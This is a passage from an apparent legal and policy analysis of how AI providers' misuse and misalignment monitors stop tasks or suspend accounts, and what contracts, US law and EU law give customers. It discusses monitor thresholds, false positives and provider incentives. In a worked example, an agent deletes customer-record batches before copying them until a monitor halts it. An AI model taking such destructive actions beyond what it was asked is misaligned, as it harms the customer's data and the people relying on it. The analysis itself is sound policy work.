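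It's also unclear whether stopping one conversation counts as a suspension. OpenAI's right to "limit or suspend" access could well cover it. Anthropic's clause covers suspending access to a portion of its services, which fits a single refusal less well. If the suspension clause doesn't apply, a customer could argue that the service was defective. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but the documentation describes the misalignment monitor and its 403 error, so a wrongful stop arguably doesn't break that promise.

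Suppose a developer has paid a provider $6,000 over the past year, and a wrongful stop costs it $2,000 in staff time and $30,000 in lost profits. OpenAI's terms exclude lost profits, so the developer could recover at most $2,000, and only if it showed that OpenAI broke the contract. With AWS or Anthropic, it would probably recover nothing if a suspension caused the loss. OpenAI's limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A provider that kept stopping the same task after the customer had proved it legitimate might come close to gross negligence, but a single false flag almost certainly wouldn't.

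### What a government customer can get

A customer with more bargaining power can get better terms. OpenAI has separate terms for US government buyers, which the federal purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. Under these terms, OpenAI can suspend access only if the law requires it or to deal with a Security Emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. A policy violation alone is not enough. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract during a formal dispute. An ordinary company would probably find that more useful than a higher limit on damages.

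Ordinary customers have lost some protection against suspension. Under its earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to let a customer resolve the issue before suspension, and policy violations had to be "repeated or material". Under the May 2025 agreement that replaced those terms, any violation is enough. OpenAI still promises an effort to give notice, but no longer an effort to let the customer resolve the issue first.

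### Causing, explaining and paying

Being responsible for a loss can mean having helped to cause it, owing someone an explanation for it, or having to pay for it. In the database migration that OpenAI's monitor stopped halfway, these responsibilities could easily fall on different parties.

Suppose a retailer owns the customer records and its engineer gives the instruction to "move" them. The migration tool comes from a small software firm, which buys access to the model through a cloud reseller. The retailer is the end user and the software firm is the developer. Assume the monitor works as it does in OpenAI's own API.

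| | Part in causing the loss | What it can explain | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its monitor stopped legitimate work | Why the monitor raised the flag | Probably nothing |
| Reseller | None | Whatever the provider passes on | Probably nothing |
| Software firm | Its tool let the agent delete each batch before loading it | What the agent did and where the records are | Its own repair work, and anything it owes the retailer |
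| Retailer | Its engineer didn't mention deletion | What the instruction meant | Any lost sales it can't recover from the software firm |

The stop was only one cause of the loss, since no records would have gone missing if the tool had copied each batch first. The engineer's instruction to "move" the records also contributed, though that is an ordinary word for the job.

The retailer will ask the software firm for an explanation, since that's the company it pays. The firm can show where the records are, but only the provider knows why the monitor flagged the deletion. An intermediary can also delay news of a suspension. Under a sample clause in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS notifies the intermediary, and only the intermediary has to tell the customer.

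Contracts tend to pass the cost of a stopped task down the chain from the AI provider to the reseller, the software firm and then the retailer. The provider and the reseller exclude liability for most of it, and the software firm may well do the same in its contract with the retailer. If so, the retailer bears its own lost sales, though it controls neither the monitor nor the design of the tool.

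The retailer can't sue under OpenAI's agreement, which gives no rights to third parties (16.10). If it sued on some other basis, the software firm might have to pay, because a customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application (13.2). The limit on liability doesn't apply to this duty (14.2), so the terms, read literally, could make the firm pay without limit for OpenAI's own mistake. The corresponding duty in Anthropic's terms is narrower. It covers claims about the data a customer supplies and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules (K.2).

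### The provider's incentive

These terms suggest that providers have a reason to stop too much work. The argument runs as follows:

1. The provider sets the threshold at which its monitor stops work.
2. The provider will bear much of the blame if its monitor misses a catastrophe.
3. The customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful stop.
4. The provider will therefore tend to set a stricter threshold than the total costs justify.

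The contracts strongly support the claim that customers bear the cost of wrongful stops. Providers also control the threshold, apart from exceptions such as trusted access and OpenAI's alert-only monitoring of unlinked requests. The claim about blame is plausible, because a major attack using a provider's model would damage the provider's reputation. The victims might also sue, and the limits in a customer's contract wouldn't bind them because they never agreed to those limits.

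But the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone. It also requires that the provider bear a larger share of the harm from a missed flag than of the cost of a wrongful stop. Call these shares m and c. Under the earlier stopping rule, a stop is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is right, π, is greater than C / (C + aL), where C is the cost of a wrongful stop and aL is the harm that a stop could still avoid. A provider that counted only its own costs would instead stop the work if

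π > cC / (cC + maL).

The two rules agree when m and c are equal. If a wrongful stop costs $2,000 and the avoidable harm is $100,000, the provider's threshold depends on its shares like this:

| Provider's share of the cost of a wrongful stop | Provider's share of the missed harm | It stops work if the flag's chance of being right is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.2% |
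| 5% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 9.1% |

A provider that bears half the cost of the harm its monitor misses, but only 5% of the cost of a wrongful stop, would stop tasks on flags ten times weaker than it should. If it still bore 5% of the cost of a wrongful stop but only 1% of the cost of missed harm, it would let some tasks continue that it should stop.

The harm from a serious attack falls mainly on outsiders, such as patients whose hospital can't use its computers. They have no contract with the provider and may struggle to prove that its monitor should have caught the attack. They also can't collect more than the provider and its insurers have. In a large enough catastrophe, the provider therefore bears only a small share of the harm, which may give it an incentive to stop too few tasks. When OpenAI let its own hacking test continue in June, Hugging Face suffered much of the resulting damage.

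A wrongful stop costs the provider some revenue, mostly through the risk of losing the customer. If finishing the migration would have earned the provider $5, its immediate loss is only 0.25% of the customer's $2,000 loss. But if the customer spends $20,000 a year and the stop creates a 5% chance that it will leave, the provider can expect to lose $1,000 of revenue in the first year, half as much as the customer lost.

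Wrongly stopped tasks only put pressure on a provider if its customers can credibly threaten to switch. To do that, they would need to know which competitor makes fewer mistakes, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their false positive rates. Moving a product to another model also takes work. And because false flags cluster on groups such as security researchers, a provider can annoy those customers while most others hardly notice.

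Complaints seem to have some effect, though. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, which avoided a delay but put the burden on its customers, as the incentive argument would predict. It relaxed the rules two months later.

The argument is weaker for misalignment monitors. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's database, the customer bears most of the harm, as it would if a monitor wrongly stopped the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features", though it's unclear whether that includes agents that developers build on the API. If the provider bears little of either loss, it has no clear contractual reason to favor one kind of error over the other. Where an agent can damage only the customer's own data, it would make sense to let the customer choose the threshold.

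I would therefore expect excessive stops mainly where

 a missed flag would embarrass the provider without being catastrophic, as with a widely reported fraud.

Compensating customers for confirmed wrongful stops would reduce the problem. If a stop cost a developer $2,000 and the provider credited the developer $500, the provider would bear at least a quarter of the cost. But the provider would then have a reason not to confirm that a stop was wrongful, so someone else might need to decide.

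### What developers can do

There is a good case for leaving part of the cost with developers. A migration can fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as a lost connection or a power cut, and software that loses records whenever a request fails is badly designed. The developer can prevent the damage much more cheaply than the provider, which can't see the database. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups (2.3), and OpenAI requires users of its agentic features to provide oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences (14(b)).

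For the migration, the developer could back up the old database and check that the backup works, in addition to copying data before deleting it and asking a person to approve the first deletion. It could also record completed steps and make each one safe to repeat, so that another agent or an ordinary script can take over.

If these precautions reduce the cost of a wrongful stop from $2,000 to $200, they save an average of $18 per run when the monitor wrongly stops 1% of runs, but only $1.80 when it wrongly stops 0.1%. Basic backups are worthwhile anyway because they protect against other failures. But a developer considering something more expensive, such as having a person on call all night, can't work out whether it's worth the money without knowing how often the monitor wrongly stops a run.

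Precautions can protect the data but may not keep the product running. If a seven-day suspension begins without warning, a company that answers its clients' questions through the API can do little unless it already has a second provider ready. Having one ready requires testing the product on two models, and the second provider's monitor may flag the same work. Even a few hours' warning would let the company finish its running tasks or hand them over to people.

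If the provider doesn't give a reason for a stop, the developer will also find it hard to prevent the next one. If OpenAI told the software firm that an unmentioned deletion had triggered the flag, the firm could add a confirmation screen the same day. Without that information, it might change the wrong part of the tool. It's reasonable to expect a developer to prepare for a first stop, but much less reasonable to blame it for a second if the provider hasn't explained the first.

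### What United States law adds

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for most customers outside Europe, and European statutes may limit such terms further. California law implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every contract, so a provider that suspended a customer on a pretext could be in breach, but this duty doesn't usually override an express right to suspend. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code also prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law. A genuine classifier error is unlikely to count as fraud or wilful injury.

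Legal action would usually come too late to save a stopped task. Before starting arbitration, the parties must try to settle the dispute informally, for 60 days under OpenAI's May 2025 terms and 45 days under Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms let either side seek equitable relief, which includes court orders, so a customer could ask a judge to order that its access be restored. OpenAI's exception for such orders covers only abuse or unauthorised use of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so it is of little use to a suspended customer.

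It is unclear whether any US court or regulator has ruled on an AI provider wrongly stopping a task. Published judgments would be an incomplete record, because the standard terms require arbitration for most disputes, and arbitration is usually private.

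## Rights to reasons and review under European Union law

European Union law often entitles people to know why an automated system acted against them, and sometimes to have a person review the decision. API customers get only part of this protection, because the laws with the strongest rights were written for social networks, online marketplaces and private individuals.

| Law | Does it cover an AI API? | Does it protect a business customer? | What it requires after a wrongful stop |
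|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 14 and 17 | Probably, where the provider stores the customer's content | Yes | Fair enforcement and written reasons, if the customer's content was the ground |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Almost certainly not | Yes | A complaint that software alone can't decide, and an outside dispute body |
| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 4 | Almost certainly not | Yes | Reasons, and usually 30 days' notice of termination |
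| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, where the provider uses personal data | Only individuals, including sole traders | An explanation and human review of a significant automated decision |
| Data Act, Article 13 | Only contract terms about data | Yes | The customer isn't bound by an unfair term |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most capable models | No | Nothing |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the Data Act and repeal Regulation 2019/1150. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has also adopted a position. Parliament was still discussing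 the proposal in November, so the existing texts apply for now. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has already amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

### Is an AI API a hosting service?

The *Digital Services Act* (2022) of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, or DSA, regulates intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information. It protects any "recipient of the service", so business customers have the same rights as private ones. It is unclear whether an API counts as an intermediary service.

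A provider's duties depend on the type of service it offers. Article 14 applies to every intermediary. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also disseminate that information to the public.

An API is arguably a hosting service. OpenAI stores API responses by default, and developers can also keep conversations on its servers and upload files for the model to use. The DSA's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) list cloud computing and file storage as examples of hosting. The definition of an online platform excludes services that publish information only as a minor feature, but the definition of hosting has no similar exception for services that store information only as a minor feature. The DSA's definition of content moderation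 also fits a misuse monitor well, since it covers automated detection of content that breaks a provider's terms and suspension of the account of whoever supplied it.

The main argument against classifying an AI API as a hosting service is that customers pay for the model's answers, and storage only supports providing them. When the Court of Justice classified Uber's service in 2017, it looked at the main component, transport, and did not treat the app as a separate service. A court could likewise treat the storage of conversations as part of a service whose main component is generating text. The model's output also isn't information that the customer provided, and a customer with zero data retention has no stored conversations to cite.

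Another objection is that, under this reading, every online accounting program that saves a customer's files would count as a host. That seems less absurd given that cloud computing is on the list of examples, and having to give reasons for closing an account would probably not be a serious burden for an accounting company.

It is probably best to classify the API feature by feature. One of the DSA's recitals provides for this, since a company that offers several services has to follow the DSA only for those within its scope. Stored conversations and uploaded files would then count as hosting, but generating an answer and immediately discarding it would not. The Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on the question, and a provider could defend the opposite view.

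It is much harder to argue that an API is an online platform. An online platform disseminates information to the public, which means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people at the request of whoever supplied it. An API returns the answer to the developer, and if the developer publishes it on its own forum, the developer runs the platform. The recitals also exclude cloud services that only provide the infrastructure for someone else's website.

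ChatGPT is more plausibly a platform than the API is, at least partly, because its users can publish conversations and share custom versions of the chatbot. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account over a chatbot they published may therefore have stronger rights than a company that loses the API account its whole product depends on.

### What the Digital Services Act would require

Under Article 14, a provider must describe its restrictions in its terms, including its use of algorithms and human review. It must also apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to the customer's legitimate interests. If a provider suspended 20,000 end users because of one person's prompts when it could have blocked only that person, the suspension would be hard to defend as proportionate.

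Under Article 17, a hosting provider must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends or terminates an account, or part of a service, because the customer's content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement has to reach the customer no later than the date the restriction takes effect, and must include:

- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the provider used automated means to detect the content or to decide
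- the contract term it relied on, and why the content broke that term
- how the customer can challenge the decision.

These reasons must be specific enough for the customer to use those remedies effectively. A notice that gives only "Cyber Abuse" as the ground, as some OpenAI customers describe, would almost certainly not be specific enough. The duty does not require a full transcript, and a provider could reasonably leave out how its classifier works, but it would be much harder to justify not identifying the requests that were the problem.

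Article 17 applies only if the provider acted because of information that the customer supplied, such as a prompt flagged for misuse. When a misalignment monitor stops an agent, though, the customer's instruction may have been acceptable, and the monitor is reacting to what the model did with it. The customer hasn't broken any rule, and so probably has no right to reasons under the article. Oddly, this gives an innocent customer less right to an explanation than one suspected of a cyberattack. The result follows from the DSA's purpose, which is to protect people's content from arbitrary removal.

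The same gap affects suspensions caused by software faults. If OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026 came from a fault that never involved anyone's content, Article 17 may not have applied to them.

If an API did count as an online platform, the customer would have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20 requires the provider to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows the decision was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the provider can't make them solely by automated means. A rejection within seconds, like the one a bot developer reported getting from OpenAI, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

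The customer could then take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the customer pays at most a small fee. If the platform loses, it must pay the body's fees, but the decision doesn't bind the platform.

### The regulation on platforms and business users

Regulation 2019/1150, usually called the platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation, gives companies such as hotels, shops and app developers rights against the platforms through which they reach consumers.

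Under Article 4, a platform that restricts or suspends what a business offers must give a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. If it ends the whole service, it must normally send the reasons 30 days ahead. The notice period doesn't apply if the law requires faster action or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. In every case, the business must have a chance to clarify the facts through the platform's complaints system. If the platform reverses its decision, it must restore the business's access without undue delay.

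These rules would let a suspended API customer find out what the allegation was and answer it, and would give a customer facing termination a month to move its product to another model.

The regulation is of limited use to developers because it covers only online intermediation services and, for some purposes, search engines. An intermediation service must allow businesses to offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of facilitating direct transactions between them. A marketplace does this by showing a shop's products to buyers, whereas an API supplies text to developers, who have to find their own customers. An accounting firm's clients, for example, may never know which model wrote their answers, let alone have found the firm through it. One recital also excludes interfaces that merely connect hardware and applications.

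Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, reads the definition even more narrowly, as requiring the platform to have contracts with both the business and the consumer. This may be too strict, because the text of the regulation mentions only the contract with the business. An API doesn't meet the definition on either reading, because it doesn't connect businesses with consumers. A store inside ChatGPT where developers sell apps to consumers would fit much better.

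Göhsl wants lawmakers to use the proposed repeal to rewrite the definition to account for AI agents that act for a shopper or a business. The definition matters beyond this regulation because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, also uses it. But even a definition that covered these agents wouldn't necessarily cover the APIs they run on.

In March 2026, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to the repeal in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, arguing that the DSA gives businesses less protection. The DSA's complaints system covers decisions about illegal content and alleged breaches of the platform's terms, while the P2B system also covers technical problems and other measures that affect a business. A business mistakenly suspended because of a software fault might therefore be able to complain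 only under the P2B system.

Article 4 is unlikely to be repealed soon, because even the Commission's proposal would keep it in force until the end of 2032. The Council's position would repeal only parts of the regulation.

### Automated decisions about individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers AI APIs whether or not they count as hosting services, because it applies to any organisation that processes personal data in the course of business in the EU. Personal data includes a name, an email address and a list of flags recorded against an identifiable customer. But the GDPR protects only natural persons (human beings), and a recital specifically excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details.

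Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may not make a decision about a person based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

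Closing a freelancer's paid account probably has a serious enough effect for Article 22 to apply. It ends a contract, which data protection authorities have given as an example of a legal effect, and it may also end the freelancer's income. Blocking a single answer usually wouldn't be serious enough. Stopping an agent run falls between the two, and Article 22 would apply only if the effect were unusually serious.

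Two judgments of the Court of Justice, both about credit scores, show how far these rights go. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, would not have been responsible for it.

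An AI provider and a developer can divide a decision in a similar way. Suppose a provider flags a safety identifier for cyber misuse and warns the developer. Having no other evidence to go on, the developer closes that end user's account. The end user could argue that the provider's flag was the real decision. The comparison is imperfect because a credit score predicts whether someone will pay, while a flag concerns what someone has already done. But in both cases, the company that acts relies on an assessment it can't check.

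The end user may first have to show that the provider holds personal data about them, because the developer may have sent only a hash of an email address. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants to add a provision on when coded data counts as personal, following a recent judgment. The same coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the person but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. A provider might therefore argue that it blocked only a string of characters, but that argument would be weaker if it also held conversations in which the person gave their name.

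The second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Providing an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. It may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

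For a suspended freelancer, a useful explanation might be that the provider counted 40 requests as exploit development, that 25 were enough to close the account, and that it had no record of permission from the system's owner. The freelancer could then check the 40 requests and supply proof of permission.

A provider will worry that if it discloses a threshold of 25, attackers will stop at 24. The Court dealt with a similar problem with trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. It is unclear whether a provider could use the same procedure to protect its thresholds, but doing so would be better than telling the customer nothing, and it would let someone outside the company check the reason.

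### When a person has reviewed the flag

A provider can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person has to have real influence over the outcome. An employee who confirms every flag without the time, information or authority to reject one wouldn't be enough.

Four Uber drivers tested this in a situation close to an API suspension. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how they challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

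When Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts, it said in its notice that its team had reviewed the automated signals. If the reviewers checked only that the signals existed, a court might find that review symbolic too. But Belo is a company, so Article 22 wouldn't have protected it even in Europe. Its employees could have asked for data about themselves, such as the flags on their accounts, but the decision to suspend the company wasn't about any of them individually.

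If a freelancer's case gets a genuine review before the suspension, the freelancer can't insist on the detailed explanation of an automated decision, or on another review. Article 15 still gives them access to their own data, normally within one month, though the provider can extend this by two months for complex requests.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could make these rights harder to use. At present, nobody has to give a reason for an access request, but the proposal could let organisations resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for a dispute. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases and concluded that workers would have had more difficulty getting the information they needed. A provider could resist on the same grounds if a freelancer asked for the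 flagged API requests in order to contest a ban.

The Council's version seems less threatening to suspended customers. Lewis Silkin explains that a request could be excessive if the organisation can prove an abusive intention, for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from a suspended customer would fall far short of that.

The Commission also wants to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automatic suspensions easier for a provider to justify, though the customer would keep the right to human review afterwards. In Parliament, a joint draft report from June kept most of an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

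### Unfair terms about data

Under Article 13 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a business isn't bound by an unfair term that another business has unilaterally imposed on it. A term counts as imposed if the customer tried to negotiate it but couldn't influence it, and the supplier has to prove that a term wasn't imposed. A developer that clicks "I agree" may therefore have a weaker case than one that asked for a change and was refused.

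Some terms are always unfair, such as one that excludes the supplier's liability for gross negligence. Others are presumed unfair, such as one that lets the supplier terminate the contract at "unreasonably short notice" without serious grounds. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on how easily the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much the termination would cost the customer.

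Article 13 applies only to terms about access to data and its use, or about liability, remedies and termination in relation to data obligations. According to a recital, the unfairness test doesn't extend to other parts of the same contract. A clause that lets a provider close an API account overnight may therefore fall outside the article, although it seems covered at first sight.

An API customer whose access is terminated mainly loses the use of the model, which is a computing service, but may also lose stored conversations and uploaded files. So the clause is probably open to challenge where it cuts the customer off from its data, but not where it ends access to the model. A developer might recover its stored responses but still lack the model access its product needs.

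The presumption concerns termination, but providers often suspend accounts first, sometimes for a long time. "Serious grounds" might also include a reasonable but mistaken suspicion of a cyberattack, which would leave the customers who most need protection from false flags without it.

Article 13 may have more effect on liability clauses. Anthropic's standard terms exclude all liability for a suspension, apparently even one that breaches the contract. If a suspension wrongly kept a European company from its own files, the company could argue that the exclusion doesn't bind it with regard to those files. It would still have to show that the provider had broken an obligation and caused a loss. The main changes to the Data Act listed in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* concern other matters, such as merging the Act with related laws and easing the rules on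 switching between cloud services.

### What the AI Act requires of monitoring

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which should include the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

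Article 55 doesn't prescribe a monitor. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Its list of possible safeguards includes monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and limiting API access to vetted users. The risks that signatories must consider include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Misuse classifiers and misalignment monitors are therefore both natural ways to comply.

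Neither the act nor the code sets a maximum false positive rate or gives customers a right to appeal. Under the code, safeguards should be appropriate to the risk, which might discourage a provider from stopping everything that looks slightly suspicious. But a developer can't enforce that standard in its own case.

The AI Act includes a right to an explanation, in Article 86, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. A monitor of API traffic isn't one of them. Developers that build on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about breaches of the act, but stopping too much legitimate work isn't in itself a breach. A developer could perhaps argue that a monitor that ends long tasks is one of the "limitations" that Article 53 requires providers to disclose to developers. That argument might get the developer better documentation,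 but probably not the monitor's error rate.

The AI Act therefore gives providers another reason to stop too much work. If a provider fails to control a systemic risk, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The act has no matching penalty for wrongful stops, so in the earlier incentive model it raises only the provider's share of the loss from missed harm.

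### A sole trader loses her account

A freelance security tester in Lisbon has an API account in her own name, and the provider stores her conversations. A bank hires her to attack its website and report the flaws. Over two weeks, the provider's monitor flags 40 of her requests. Software then closes her account for "cyber abuse", and an automatic reply rejects her appeal five seconds after she sends it.

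She should ask the provider for a statement of reasons under the DSA. She should also ask for an explanation and a human review under the GDPR, which covers her personal data. The provider may deny that its API is a hosting service covered by the DSA. She could complain to Portugal's Digital Services Coordinator, but that question might take years to settle. Her GDPR claim is stronger. The provider closed a paid account without human involvement, so it must either reverse the decision or show that an exception applies. If it relies on the exception for contracts, it must still give her a review by a person with the authority to reopen the account.

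Suppose the explanation arrives after 30 days and identifies the 40 requests. She sends the bank's written permission, and the reviewer reopens the account. By the time she learned the reason, she had lost 20 working days, which cost her €4,000 if she normally earns €200 a day from work that depends on the API. She can claim compensation under the GDPR only if she shows that a breach of that law caused the loss. If the provider had offered her a proper review on the first day, she might have no claim, even though the closure was a mistake.

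The reviewer could also accept the bank's permission as genuine and still uphold the closure, if the provider's policy bans exploit development by anyone outside its trusted access programme. The GDPR entitles her to a human decision, but it doesn't require the provider to change its policy or sell her the service.

Her position would be much weaker if the account belonged to a one-person company she worked through. Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, because the provider would have closed a company's account, even though she would be doing the same work and losing the same income.

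### A company's agent is stopped

Suppose the company in the earlier migration example is based in Munich. OpenAI's misalignment monitor stops the company's agent after batch 50 is deleted, when 1,000 customer records exist only in a temporary file. The company's account remains open.

The company has no right to human review under the GDPR because it isn't a natural person. The customers in batch 50 are natural persons, but the monitor made no decision about them. The DSA's duty to give reasons probably doesn't apply either, even if storing the conversation counts as hosting, because the monitor flagged the agent's deletion and not anything the company had supplied. The Data Act's presumption about short notice is irrelevant because nobody terminated a contract. The company therefore has to rely on its contract and national law. If German law governs the contract, it may help more than EU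 law, since German courts can review unfair standard terms between businesses.

The company may have its own duties under the GDPR, however, because even a temporary, accidental loss of personal data can be a data breach. If the temporary file has disappeared and customers could suffer as a result, the company generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to report it to the data protection authority. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would extend this to 96 hours and require a report only when a high risk is likely. If an engineer restores the 1,000 records within an hour, there is probably nothing to report. Otherwise, the company may have to explain the loss to the authority, although EU law doesn't oblige the provider to tell the company why it stopped the agent.

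## Three existing review systems as models for an appeal

For now, a useful appeal for customers like the Munich company would have to come from the providers. They could copy parts of three systems that let people challenge automated decisions about videos, social media posts and work accounts. These systems weren't built for AI agents, and the biggest difference is urgency. A video that YouTube restores after a month usually still has most of its value, but a stopped agent run can lose its value within minutes.

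### YouTube's Content ID

Content ID is YouTube's system for detecting copyrighted material. Record labels, film studios and other rightsholders supply reference files, and software compares new uploads with them. A match leads to a claim, which can block the video or send its advertising revenue to the rightsholder. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that most claims involve no human.

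An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can go through three stages:

| Stage | What the rightsholder must do | Deadline | If the rightsholder does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Release the claim, reinstate it or request removal of the video | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | Release the claim or file a legal request to remove the video | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| Counter notification | Show that it has started a court case | 10 business days | YouTube restores the video |

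If every answer comes on the last day, this takes about seven weeks, plus whatever time the uploader needs.

In 2025, YouTube uploaders disputed 12.8 million copyright claims, or 0.51% of the total. They won 67.42% of those disputes, which removed about 8.7 million claims. Of those who lost and appealed, 75% won. But YouTube counts a dispute as won if the rightsholder doesn't answer in time, so some of the removed claims may have been valid.

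The low dispute rate doesn't show that the undisputed 99.5% of claims were correct. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to a similar reading of YouTube's 2021 figures, arguing that users can't show their anger by leaving when they have no comparable site to move to. Many uploaders also give up after losing a dispute. In the second half of 2023, they appealed only 6% of the disputes they had lost, although 54% of appeals in that period succeeded.

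The most useful feature for an API appeal to copy is that a claim lapses if nobody defends it. OpenAI sets itself no deadline for answering appeals, so a suspended customer can wait indefinitely. A provider could promise that a flag will stop counting against an account if no reviewer confirms it within, say, seven days. The same rule would be reckless for a withheld answer about a pathogen, because the provider would then release the answer if it had too few staff to review it in time.

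YouTube also limits the damage during a dispute. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, ads continue to run, and if the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds all the revenue until the dispute is over. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to keep the conversation ready to resume, but this would help less because the provider can't put the customer's database, or the people waiting to use it, on hold.

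YouTube offers a faster appeal for blocked videos. *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains that some uploaders can skip the 30-day stage and go straight to the seven-day one. An API should also handle appeals faster when waiting does more harm, though seven days would be far too long for a stopped run.

YouTube can handle millions of disputes largely because rightsholders review them. An AI provider has no outside accuser to share the work, so it would have to pay for every review itself and would be judging its own monitor.

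### Out-of-court dispute bodies

The DSA lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, though it almost certainly doesn't give API customers this right. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. It checks that a dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content. If the content arrives, its staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days per decision and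 these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platform overturned after a review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after a review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre therefore overturned 59% of the decisions it could actually review. The default decisions say nothing about whether the platform was right.

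The centre had the least success with account suspensions, the cases most like an API ban. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and overturned about a third of those. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but they often say they can't find it or send something useless, such as the user's profile text. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) describes weekly messages from frustrated users. Hughes runs the centre, so he has an interest in blaming the platforms, but its own figures support the complaint.

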